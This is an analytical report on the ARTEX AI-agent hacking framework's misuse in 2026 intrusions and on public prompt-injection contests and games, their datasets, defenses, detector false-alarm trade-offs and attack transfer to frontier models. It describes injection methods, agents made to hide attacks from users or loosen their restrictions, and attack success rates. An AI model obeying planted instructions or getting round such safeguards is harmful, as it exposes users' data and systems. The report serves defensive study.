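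The group probably didn't get into all 2,250 accounts. The FBI's notice says the compromise "enabled access" to them, but the version reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. The weaker wording fits Microsoft's findings better. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that most of the group's targeting failed, though the group gained lasting high-level access at many organizations. In several cases it had administrator privileges less than three hours after picking the target.

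Other users wanted money. According to the FBI, they broke into financial institutions in South Korea and stole the personal details of some 67,000 people. In *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, Greig (2026) reports that Japanese institutions were also victims. Greig also reports an Amazon investigation into groups that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then used them to run agents that looked for more.

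McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, warn that many unrelated operators use ARTEX. Their employer, the cloud-security company Wiz, was tracking a dozen campaigns in November. They linked one of these, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organizations. In the successful break-in they describe, the operator stole stored passwords and private code, and gained full control of a cluster of servers.

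Not every attack that autumn involved ARTEX. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, list nine companies that disclosed security incidents in October. Three of them reported signs of a swarm of agents, but no single flaw or supplier connected the nine cases. Several large computer outages began around the time of the FBI's notice, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking them to the tool. In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) called ARTEX one example of a broader shift toward automated attacks. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, but does not say how many involved ARTEX.

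Autumn-27, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as the Chinese engineer Li Puhua, took the code off GitHub around October 8, 74 days after releasing it. In a statement of that date, the developer denied any connection with the attacks and said ARTEX was for learning, research and authorized testing. The developer also said the project would get no more updates and would become closed source.

### The copies that remained

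Five weeks later, the FBI warned that attackers could still get ARTEX through archives, a paid edition called ARTEX PRO, and forks, which are copies of the code that other people maintain or modify. McCarthy and Ramati put the number of forks in the hundreds.

Investigators have also counted consoles, the web pages from which users control ARTEX. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that Censys found 1,465 machines with a console open to the internet. The FBI reports over 1,600 for early November and thinks the total number of installations is much higher, since many would be on private networks. A later count, relayed in ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), is several times larger because it includes every exposed console seen over almost six months.

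| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,465 | Machines with an exposed console | Lake |
| Over 1,600 | Exposed consoles in early November | FBI |
| 8,427 | All exposed consoles seen from June 1 to November 24 | ThreatRoundup |
| 184 | Compiled copies that the security company ReversingLabs examined, in 11 families of forks | YAC News |
| About 9,000 | Downloads of one copy with a hidden backdoor | YAC News |
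| 62 | Exposed installations running that copy, November 2 to 4 | YAC News |

Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal, so people who wanted ARTEX could still get it. This doesn't mean the withdrawal made ARTEX more popular, because much of the news coverage of the attacks also came after October 8 and may have attracted criminals, researchers and professional testers.

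The copy with a backdoor was a ready-to-run package on Docker Hub, a public software library. According to a Cloud Security Alliance research note cited by YAC News, the backdoor gave outsiders control of any computer running the package. The 62 installations were about 4% of the exposed consoles at the time. The note found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. If someone did, the victims could have included criminals as well as honest testers, whose computers often hold a list of their clients' weaknesses.

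### The link to a hacking contest

Part of ARTEX's design may have come from a hacking contest for AI agents run by the Chinese technology company Tencent. In *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon*, Xi'an Jiaotong University says the first edition had 238 teams and required fully automated agents. The second had 610. According to the project page *Cairn*, an agent of that name was the only entry to solve all 54 problems. It still finished third, so the ranking must have depended on more than the number of problems solved.

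McCarthy and Ramati list Cairn itself among the frameworks seen in real attacks, though they don't say how many victims there were or whether the attacks succeeded. Like Autumn-27, Cairn's developers say people should use it only on systems they have permission to test.

The evidence that ARTEX borrowed from Cairn is fairly good. YAC News reports that ARTEX's documentation cited Cairn as a design reference, although the two are separate tools. Cairn's agents communicate only through a shared board of "facts" and "intents" (lines of investigation that no agent has yet followed). ARTEX has a similar shared graph, and McCarthy and Ramati found numbered intents among the traces it left on victims' systems. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* mentions them too. But Cairn's agents have no fixed roles, while ARTEX separates the planner from the workers. The shared board is also much older than either tool,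 since AI researchers were using "blackboard" systems in the 1970s.

It is much harder to show that contest practice made the attacks possible. Cairn's developers say they did no training or tuning, and that the whole system first ran at 4 a.m. on the day of the contest. They had a reason to stress this, since it makes their result more impressive. If it is true, Cairn didn't acquire its ability by practicing on Tencent's targets.

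The contest gave useful information to anyone building a similar tool, because it picked out one design from hundreds and showed that it worked. It may also have given Cairn's developers a reason to build it. However, no one has shown that Autumn-27 chose the design because of the contest result, or that ARTEX would have worked less well with a different one. The general idea was also available elsewhere. Stanford researchers had released a hacking agent called ARTEMIS in December 2025, and Cisco Talos describes several other frameworks, including PentAGI, with more than 700 installations reachable online. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) says the company reported in September that some attackers had begun to move from simple prompting to agents.

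### What defenders got from the release

Autumn-27 meant ARTEX for authorized testing, and some people use it that way. ThreatRoundup notes that researchers and professional testers run some of the exposed consoles. The FBI's December notice recommends automated testing, which ARTEX and similar frameworks can do, because occasional tests by people don't show how a network would cope with automated attacks.

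No one has published a count of the flaws that testers found with ARTEX and fixed. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* gives the closest available figure for misuse, reporting that at least a tenth of the exposed installations ran alongside other malicious tools. If a tenth of ARTEX's users were attackers, the malicious share would be more than twice 3.8%, the highest break-even point in the invented cases for labs. But testers use many of the same tools as criminals, and careful testers would keep their consoles off the public internet, so those installations would not be counted. The true share could therefore be much higher or lower than a tenth.

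Public code also makes a tool easier to recognize. ReversingLabs used its 184 samples to develop ways to detect ARTEX and its forks. The FBI tells defenders to look for the word "artex" in the labels that programs attach to their web requests, and for accounts created within seconds of each other. Attackers can easily change these labels, and some forks already have other names, such as AntiFox and ScopeWeaver. Detection based on behavior should last longer. Wiz caught one campaign with rules that work whichever framework the attacker uses, so defenders could have written them without ARTEX's code.

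Huntress reports more than 270 commands in an hour during ARTEX-assisted intrusions. This activity is conspicuous, but an alarm helps only if someone responds in time. The FBI warns that attackers may finish before defenders can coordinate, and advises organizations to let software cut off stolen accounts and infected machines automatically and have people review the decision afterwards.

Defenders have also benefited from attackers' carelessness. ARTEX's console was open to the internet by default, and many operators never closed it or changed the standard password. In one case, Wiz followed an attack from both sides because the operator's logs had leaked. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an agent that published a fake AI model designed to steal credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the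 agent's own machine and posted its operator's secrets online. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a version that set off no warning, but the host, Hugging Face, removed everything that day. The security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

It is odd to credit this benefit to the public release, since it depends on criminals continuing to make beginners' mistakes. Anyone who maintains a fork can close the console by default. These cases may also make attackers look more careless than they are, because investigators learn most about those who leave their logs publicly accessible.

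### How much was due to the AI models?

ARTEX can't plan without an AI model. The FBI found that attackers most often connected it to DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap, capable enough and showed no safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. Some attackers used American models, including GPT-5.4, which ran the agent that exposed its own operator.

Cairn's contest result suggests that much of the ability comes from the models, because Cairn had no special hacking tools and its workers were ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. McCarthy and Ramati have also seen attackers use their own frameworks and Hermes, a general-purpose agent program. An attacker without ARTEX could therefore have done something similar, perhaps with more work.

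ARTEX may have mattered mainly because it saved attackers work. The FBI says that it lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, such people gain the most from a release. The unprotected consoles suggest that many users were inexperienced. But Storm-0940, which carried out the best-documented campaign, has been active since 2021 and is not a group of beginners. For experienced users like these, ARTEX mostly added speed and scale. ThreatRoundup points out that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

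To separate ARTEX's contribution from the model's, researchers could have people of varying skill attack the same closed practice network with the same model, some using ARTEX and others a general-purpose agent program. If both groups got equally far, ARTEX's release would have added little to what the model already offered. If only the experienced people succeeded without ARTEX, that would support the FBI's claim about beginners.

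### Why withdrawing a tool is not like withdrawing a lab

The withdrawal failed because Autumn-27 had released ARTEX under an open-source license that lets anyone copy, change and republish the code, and could not recall the copies people already had. By October, the attackers had copies. Removing the original ended official updates and took away the easiest place to find the tool, which may have deterred some people. But it also left everyone, including honest testers, dependent on copies from strangers, with no official version in which to fix faults such as the open console.

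Autumn-27 had very little control over the tool once its code was public, so a developer who wants to limit misuse has to do so before publishing. Autumn-27 could have given the tool only to known testers at first, or at least shipped it with the console closed. Neither step would have guaranteed that attackers couldn't misuse it, since Cobalt Strike has been pirated.

The maker of a published practice lab couldn't recall every copy either, but the remaining copies would matter less. If the AI Security Consortium withdrew AI Goat, those copies would still contain only an invented shop, whereas a copy of ARTEX works against any target the user enters.

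The attacks also had little to do with what AI practice labs teach. The FBI's list of how ARTEX users got into their victims' systems consists of familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, flawed web applications and misplaced trust between companies' cloud accounts, and doesn't include prompt injection. Older web labs such as DVWA teach some of the same flaws, but an ARTEX user can have the agents exploit them without learning how.

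The FBI's December notice does mention prompt injection, as something for defenders to prepare for. It advises organizations to design any AI tool that reads outside text, such as emails or invoices, so that it cannot make payments or change records without a person's approval. A developer could learn to do that in an afternoon with a practice lab, but not by running ARTEX.

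## What do public AI hacking games give to defenders?

The host of an online AI hacking game sees every attack players try. Gandalf, for example, runs on the servers of the AI-security company Lakera, which can study both the failed attempts and the one that worked. The maker of a downloadable lab such as AI Goat never sees what learners do with it. A host can also change or close the game quickly, whereas Autumn-27 could not recall the copies of ARTEX.

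The break-even formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only learners who go on to do defensive work. In a hosted game, even a would-be criminal supplies attacks that the host can use to test a defense. If the attempts of every ten players prevented as much harm as one extra trained defender, the break-even share of malicious players in the invented base case would rise from about 0.4% to 0.6%. The actual benefit depends on what defenders do with the attacks.

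### The games of 2023

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts, competing for $37,500 in prizes. Each of the ten challenges gave a model an ordinary task, such as translation, and players had to make it produce a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. Players solved nine of the challenges within days, although the organizers had believed they were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis. Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that a developer can't defend a model just by giving it better instructions.

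In Tensor Trust, players had to defend as well as attack. Each had a virtual bank account guarded by a language model that was supposed to open it only for a secret code. Players wrote instructions for their own model and tried to trick the models guarding other accounts. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed the game's 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. About 416,000 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded.

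*Tensor Trust* (2023) turns some of the data from its game into two tests of how well models resist attack. It reports that many of the attacks also worked on models the game didn't use, and that players' strategies made it easier to attack real applications. The data is therefore useful for both testing products and attacking them.

### Games that compare defenses

More than a million people have played Gandalf since May 2023, sending over 40 million prompts and password guesses. In late 2024, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (*Gandalf the Red*, 2025) ran a randomized version that assigned 15,448 players to different models and tasks and varied the order of the main defenses. Random assignment made the comparisons fairer because skilled players could not all choose the same target.

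The three main defenses were a check for forbidden words, a second model that reviewed the conversation, and detailed instructions to the chatbot. Only 14.5% of the attacks that the researchers re-sent failed against every one of the three, so each defense caught attacks that another missed. Players who reached the final level had already beaten each defense separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them, depending on the task, beat all three together.

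Players also solved fewer levels against a chatbot with a narrow job. With one of the models, they solved 1.5 levels on average against a general assistant and 1.0 against a chatbot that only summarized text. In a simulation, ending a session after three flagged messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had slipped past every filter. A real product can limit attempts this way, even if attackers have unlimited attempts in a downloadable lab.

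*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which players sent emails containing planted instructions to a simulated email assistant. An attempt succeeded if the email turned up in the assistant's search, escaped detection, and made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, and fewer than 1% of first-round attempts succeeded.

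The organizers then strengthened the defenses, partly by adding a blocklist of players' first-round attacks and close paraphrases of them, and ran a second round. In the first round, about 17% of the teams that tried the hardest search task against GPT-4o-mini beat all the defenses combined. In the second round, which used only the two simpler email tasks, no one beat all the defenses on that model. But the organizers had also updated the detectors and the assistant's instructions, so the result doesn't show how much the blocklist helped.

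Participants attacked a larger range of agents in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Participants usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide the attack from the user. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

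Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so players showed no sign of running out of attacks. A very large supply of attacks would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the supply is that large. Nobody repaired the models during the contest, and players could adapt a successful attack to other scenarios.

### Who gets the attacks?

Later hosts have tended to publish less. For *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) collected attacks through a newer Gandalf game about AI agents, but withheld the 210 strongest from the public data.

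| Game | Players | Attempts | What outsiders can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 | The prompts |
| Tensor Trust | 3,244 who attacked others | 563,349 | Nearly all attacks and saved defenses |
| Gandalf, randomized version | 15,448 | 279,675 | The prompts, without personal information |
| Gandalf Agent Breaker | 947 | 194,331 different attacks | A weaker set |
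| LLMail-Inject | 839 | 461,640 | All submissions |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 | About 272,000 | 95 successful attacks |

Schulhoff and colleagues published their data because jailbreaks were already easy to find online and the data contained no harmful content. Bazinska and colleagues withheld their 210 strongest attacks, partly out of caution and partly to stop model makers from tuning their products to the test. Outside defenders therefore get an easier test. The public attacks scored 0.18 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the withheld ones scored 0.56.

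The Arena's organizers gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights. The two government institutes received everything. The 95 public attacks, about 1% of the successes, worked on a Qwen model but on no closed models. A small developer who builds on a closed model must therefore rely mostly on the model's maker to use the data well.

Defenders' best-documented use of these games is to test existing defenses. Bazinska and colleagues used their strongest attacks to compare 34 models. Letting a model reason before answering generally made it more secure, but choosing a larger model made no consistent difference. Developers can use these findings without seeing the attacks.

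Players' attacks can also reveal side effects of a defense. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an ordinary Llama model and Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, on 4,300 LLMail-Inject attacks. Both models were asked to summarize the emails and report anything suspicious. Neither obeyed the planted instructions, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model, so a security team would have received fewer warnings.

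Researchers have also tried to build filters from the data. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) used HackAPrompt's practice attempts, after replacing the game's target phrase with random strings. Without that change, a filter might have learned to recognize the phrase instead of the attack.

None of this measures how many real attacks the data prevented. Games played by people may become less important as a source of training data because OpenAI now trains its models on attacks from GPT-Red.

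### The cost of catching more attacks

Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran their detectors on 1,000 real Enron emails to see how many legitimate messages each would flag. This table shows the share of working attacks each detector caught. An attack counted as working if it made the assistant try to send an email.

| Detector | First-round attacks caught | Second-round attacks caught | Ordinary emails wrongly flagged |
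|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 60.4% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Detector using the Phi-3 model's internal activity | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| A language model acting as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| Several detectors combined | 99.8% | Not given | 10.0% |

The text filter raised no false alarms, but it missed many attacks and did worse on those from the second round. An updated version caught 67.8% of the first-round attacks, a modest gain. Combining detectors caught nearly all attacks but also flagged one in ten ordinary emails, which the organizers consider too many for a real product without further adjustment.

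Suppose an office receives 10,000 emails, ten of which contain attacks. At these rates, the combined detectors would catch about ten attacks and flag 999 ordinary emails, so about 99% of the alarms would be false. The text filter would catch only six attacks, but its alarms would be much more reliable. The better choice depends on whether an alarm deletes an email or only stops the assistant from acting on it.

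*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) found a similar trade-off with artificial questions for a programming tutor. One filter, NeMo Guardrails, stopped all 369 attacks but refused 18 of 111 legitimate questions. Another, Prompt Guard, refused only four legitimate questions but let through 38% of the attacks. Maiorano's own system refused none but missed 46% of the attacks. The refusal rates are rough because the test included so few legitimate questions.

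Counting refusals can also understate a defense's side effects. Pfister and colleagues found that strong protective instructions made a chatbot's ordinary answers shorter and changed their content, even when it refused nothing.

### The same attack, repaired and reused

Tensor Trust offers unusually direct evidence on whether seeing attacks helps attackers or defenders more. Players could read the full text of every attack on their account, and they used what they read both to attack and to defend.

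Chen and colleagues looked at what happened after a new kind of attack broke into an account. The owner returned within a week in only 27% of cases. In 78% of those cases the owner changed their defense, and in 45% they used the same kind of attack on someone else, with some owners doing both.

The repairs helped. After players changed their defenses, the success rate of similar attacks against them fell by 24.5 percentage points more than it did against other players (95% interval: 13.3 to 36.2). The difference was 47.4 points for identical attacks, but only 16.5 when the researchers counted looser variants as the same attack. These estimates come from somewhat different sets of break-ins, but they suggest that players often learned to stop the attack they had seen without learning to stop variants of it.

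Players mainly reused attacks that had worked. Within a week, they used 10% of the attacks that had beaten their own defense, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but that they had never received. Attacks that players had received before using them made up 8.9% of the attacks Chen and colleagues classified, but 23.2% of the successful ones.

Players who had attacked nobody in the previous week were only 0.4 points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one. For those who had made at least 50 attacks, the difference was 17.4 points. Published attacks may therefore do more to speed up active attackers than to recruit new ones. However, attacking was a normal and rewarded part of the game, so these figures don't measure how many law-abiding people would misuse the same data elsewhere.

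Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether defenders could manage with a description of the technique instead of the full attack. LLMail-Inject suggests that attackers might still benefit from such descriptions. Its researchers had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks into 12 families of technique, then write 500 new attacks from the resulting guide. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. Measuring how much the guide helped would require a comparison with attacks GPT-5.4 writes without it, but anyone can download the original data and try the same method.

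### Why knowing the attack may not lead to a fix

Developers can't patch prompt injection like an ordinary software flaw, because it exploits the same ability to follow plain-language instructions that makes a model useful. Bazinska and colleagues call such weaknesses "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched". Schulhoff and colleagues compare them to people's susceptibility to con artists, which training can reduce but perhaps never remove.

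Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even a perfect filter for suspicious wording would not be enough, because the same words can be a legitimate request or an attack. Suppose an email asks an assistant to arrange a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should help only if that is true. If it can't check, it must either trust all such emails or refuse them all.

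Researchers tested existing filters on pairs of emails they had written to differ in a single clause. In one version, that clause claimed an authority the user had never given. Two filters could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. A larger collection of players' attacks might not help much here, because the wording of such an email need not look like an attack.

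The argument is informal and depends on the assistant having no way to check the claim. A company could let the assistant look up approvals in a database that outsiders can't edit, but that would change the product's design rather than improve its filter.

Models have improved a great deal (see the next section). Willison (2026) reports a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its coding agent's automatic safety mode. Later that month, the researcher Johann Rehberger found another way to make the agent run harmful code, and said it worked 80% of the time. This would have harmed the user, although it wasn't strictly prompt injection, because the agent didn't mistake an attacker's text for an instruction. Rehberger advised running such agents in an isolated environment, without passwords or free access to the internet.

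### Is redesign the real lesson?

People who defend public games can reply that developers learn from players' attacks to limit what an agent can do instead of relying on filters. That lesson would be valuable even if nobody ever solves prompt injection.

Some of these limits are as definite as a software patch. Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul got Claude to leak a user's name, city and employer through a tool for reading web pages. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on those pages. The model could still misread a malicious page, but it could no longer send data out this way.

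Such limits make agents less useful. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 review, says that isolating outside text works but makes it harder for agents to combine information from several sources. *SecureGARD* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions against fixed rules. No attack in its main test succeeded with any of five models, but the share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from 23.4% to 61.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that the security came mostly from the rules and not from the models' ability to spot an attack. The rules may not account for all the unfinished tasks, since a weak model would fail some even without them.

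The reply is persuasive about what defenders should learn, but less so about what players learn. In Gandalf, the researchers discovered the value of narrow tasks and limited attempts by comparing thousands of sessions, while a player sees only that one trick worked and the next level is harder. In Tensor Trust, 91% of the changes players made after a break-in were rewrites of the model's instructions, the kind of defense that HackAPrompt had already shown to be weak. Players had few alternatives because the game didn't let them remove the model's ability to open the account.

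A game could let players decide which tools an assistant has and which actions need a person's approval, then score them on both the attacks they stop and the ordinary requests the assistant still completes. The host would collect designs as well as attacks, and could publish the best designs with much less risk of helping an intruder than if it published the attacks.

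## Do practice skills work against deployed frontier models?

Some of what people learn by beating a game like Gandalf, a chatbot built to be tricked, also works on real AI products. Knowing why AI agents fail and how to work out what an agent can access should stay useful for years, but the exact wording of an attack often stops working with the next model. Attackers also get less information and fewer chances against a real product than they had in the lab.

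### Which skills should last?

| What the learner picks up | Example from a lab | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | A model may obey text in a document it was only asked to summarize | As long as models read instructions and data as one stream |
| Finding what an agent can reach | An assistant that reads strangers' emails can also delete records | The method lasts, but the answer differs for every product |
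| Particular wording | A phrase that makes one model ignore its owner's rules | Often only until the next model |

A general understanding of prompt injection stays useful because the problem still has no complete fix. But it is also the part of a lab's lessons that is easiest to learn elsewhere, since introductory articles explain it.

Finding what an agent can reach takes more practice. The learner has to identify which outside text the agent reads, which private data it can access, and which of its tools could send that data out or change something. Defenders can use this skill more easily than attackers because developers have a full list of their own agent's tools and permissions, while an outsider has to discover them by trial and error.

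An attack phrase helps attackers more than developers for as long as it works. An attacker can use it immediately, whereas a developer can do little with it except add it to a set of tests. Large public contests offer the best evidence of how well successful phrases work elsewhere.

### The 2025 competition

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan AI ran a month-long contest with more than $170,000 in prizes, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents were built on 22 frontier models and used simulated tools in 44 invented settings.

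Players succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts, and did so repeatedly against every model. The success rate per session was higher, at 12.7%, because a player could make many attempts in each one. The per-session rate was 27.1% when players placed instructions in outside data, compared with 5.7% when they typed them into the chat.

The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt, the attacks made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of tasks. With ten attempts, this rose to nearly 100% for most models, including two that had not been in the contest. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

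Some attacks were close to ready-made tools. With one, a user could replace the harmful request and leave everything else unchanged, so someone copying it in 2025 needed hardly any skill. The attack worked in 58% of the tasks on one Gemini model and 33% on two models from other companies.

### Attacks copied from weak models

Gray Swan followed this contest with the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in late 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds through August 2026. In the first round, players succeeded in 3.2% of attempts, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate is not directly comparable to the earlier contest's nearly identical one, because Arena players usually had to hide the attack from the user as well.

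Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. But none of the attacks that had beaten a Qwen model with downloadable weights worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on its smaller relative, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Many practice labs use models far weaker than that Qwen model. AI Goat, for example, runs on Mistral 7B, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A phrase that worked on AI Goat will therefore probably fail against a leading product. Successful methods also differed by type of agent. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three best strategies against coding agents, against agents that use other tools and against agents that control a computer screen, and only one strategy appeared on more than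 one list.

Newer models resist most of the old attacks. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the 2025 contest, and that the success rate was still near zero after 100 attempts. That test used only 19 scenarios, but the change from 2025 is very large. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from the Arena worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

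Some products use less resistant models. *INFUSE* (2026), published in October, tested many models and found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, and that newer or more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. A company that builds on an older model may still be exposed to attacks that the leading models now resist.

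### How well do attacks work now?

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports tests with both fixed attacks and an automated attacker that adapts. This table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from public contests | 0.1% | Not given |
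| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Controlling a computer screen, automated attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, attacks written against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |

The 0.1% figure mainly measures how well copied attacks work. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models, and Anthropic reported results only for models that contestants had not attacked. Anthropic explains that models used in the contest do worse because contestants tailor their attacks to them. With 15 attempts, the copied attacks had a 1.0% chance of beating Fable 5.1 and a 24% to 53% chance of beating most models from other companies.

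The automated attacker did much better in coding, where it was tested on the same 40 tasks it had trained on and got 200 attempts at each. The stronger version succeeded at least once on 38 of them. Extra safeguards cut its success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters, but it still succeeded at least once on 36 of them. A person would rarely have a practice lab that matched the real target so closely.

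OpenAI's figures also depend on the kind of attack. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect injection in 35 worked, compared with one direct injection in 10,000. Both companies have since released newer models. On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the replacement for Fable 5.1.

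If these trends continue, model updates will hurt people who only copy attacks more than people who can devise new ones. Practice labs would then help real attackers less through solved exercises and more through teaching how to analyze an unfamiliar agent.

### Can a person transfer the skill?

The contests measured whether an attack worked on another model, not whether a person can apply a skill elsewhere. A beginner can copy a successful attack without understanding it, and an experienced tester whose old attacks all fail can still write a new one. The Qwen result shows that a particular text won't work on Opus 4.5, but someone who practiced on Qwen might still learn to beat Opus.

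Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled players had a disproportionate influence on the Arena's results. They also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several tasks and models, and four of the groups each came from a single player. The ability to find a widely useful attack therefore seems rare, even among people who enter such contests.

The Arena's steady success rate suggests that players as a group didn't get much better with practice, though those who improved could move on to harder targets.

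To measure skill transfer, researchers would need to follow the same people from a practice lab to a real product. Neither contest did this, but a newer one could. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week bug bounty (a program in which companies pay people who find flaws) for indirect injections against agents as companies sell them. In a future round, the organizers could randomly assign half of the newcomers to spend a few weeks in a practice lab first. Asking entrants which labs they had used would be less informative, because people who seek out labs are probably already keener and more skilled.

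### What makes a real target harder?

In the Arena, players saw the whole conversation, knew which action they had to cause and could try as often as they liked. The organizers also asked companies to turn off filters that normally screen the agent's inputs and outputs. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker gets only one message.

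An attacker outside the contest might not know which tools an agent has, what its user will ask, or whether it will open the page containing the attack. Repeated failed guesses can alert the AI company, which can then block the attack or close the attacker's account. Account bans work best against jailbreaks and direct injections, because someone who plants an instruction in a web page doesn't need an account.

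Chance also makes attacks less reliable. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed. A lab user can run an attack 20 times to learn how often it works, but someone attacking a stranger's assistant may never find out whether it read the message.

More attempts help attackers, though less than one might expect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The lower reported rates suggest that some targets keep resisting however often the attacker tries.

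An attacker's chance of success can depend more on the type of product than on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding setting. When the model controlled a computer screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one attempt had succeeded reached 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced that only to 57.1%. A learner who has practiced on a coding assistant could easily misjudge how hard it is to attack a product that controls a screen.

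Anthropic points out that an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes and affect every agent it works on. If each email had an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. But identical emails sent to the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so all thousand might fail.

Attackers may not know which model they are attacking. When a filter in Fable 5.1 detects certain sensitive subjects, an older Claude model answers instead. In the harder coding test, all the successful attacks came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter was meant to prevent one kind of misuse, but it made the product easier to attack in another way.

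This switching also makes claims of success hard to check. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken an earlier model, Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, already public information, SecurityWeek reports.

### What one researcher found in August 2025

The independent researcher Johann Rehberger has repeatedly broken into real AI products and reported the flaws to their makers. In August 2025 he published a report every day. Willison summarized the first 15, which covered products including ChatGPT, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. The flaws could let an attacker steal private data, run commands on a user's machine or make an agent loosen its own restrictions.

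The basic lesson of practice labs is that an agent becomes dangerous when it reads outside text and also has access to private data or powerful tools. Willison saw the same few patterns repeatedly, including a way of leaking data that had already appeared in dozens of earlier products. One attack on the coding agent OpenHands had worked on a Claude product ten months before. These repeats are good evidence that knowing what to look for remains useful across companies and models, even when the wording of a particular attack doesn't.

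Some of this work also required ordinary programming knowledge. One report described a mistake in the code that limits which folders an agent may open. Another researcher, Elad Beber, had found the same mistake independently.

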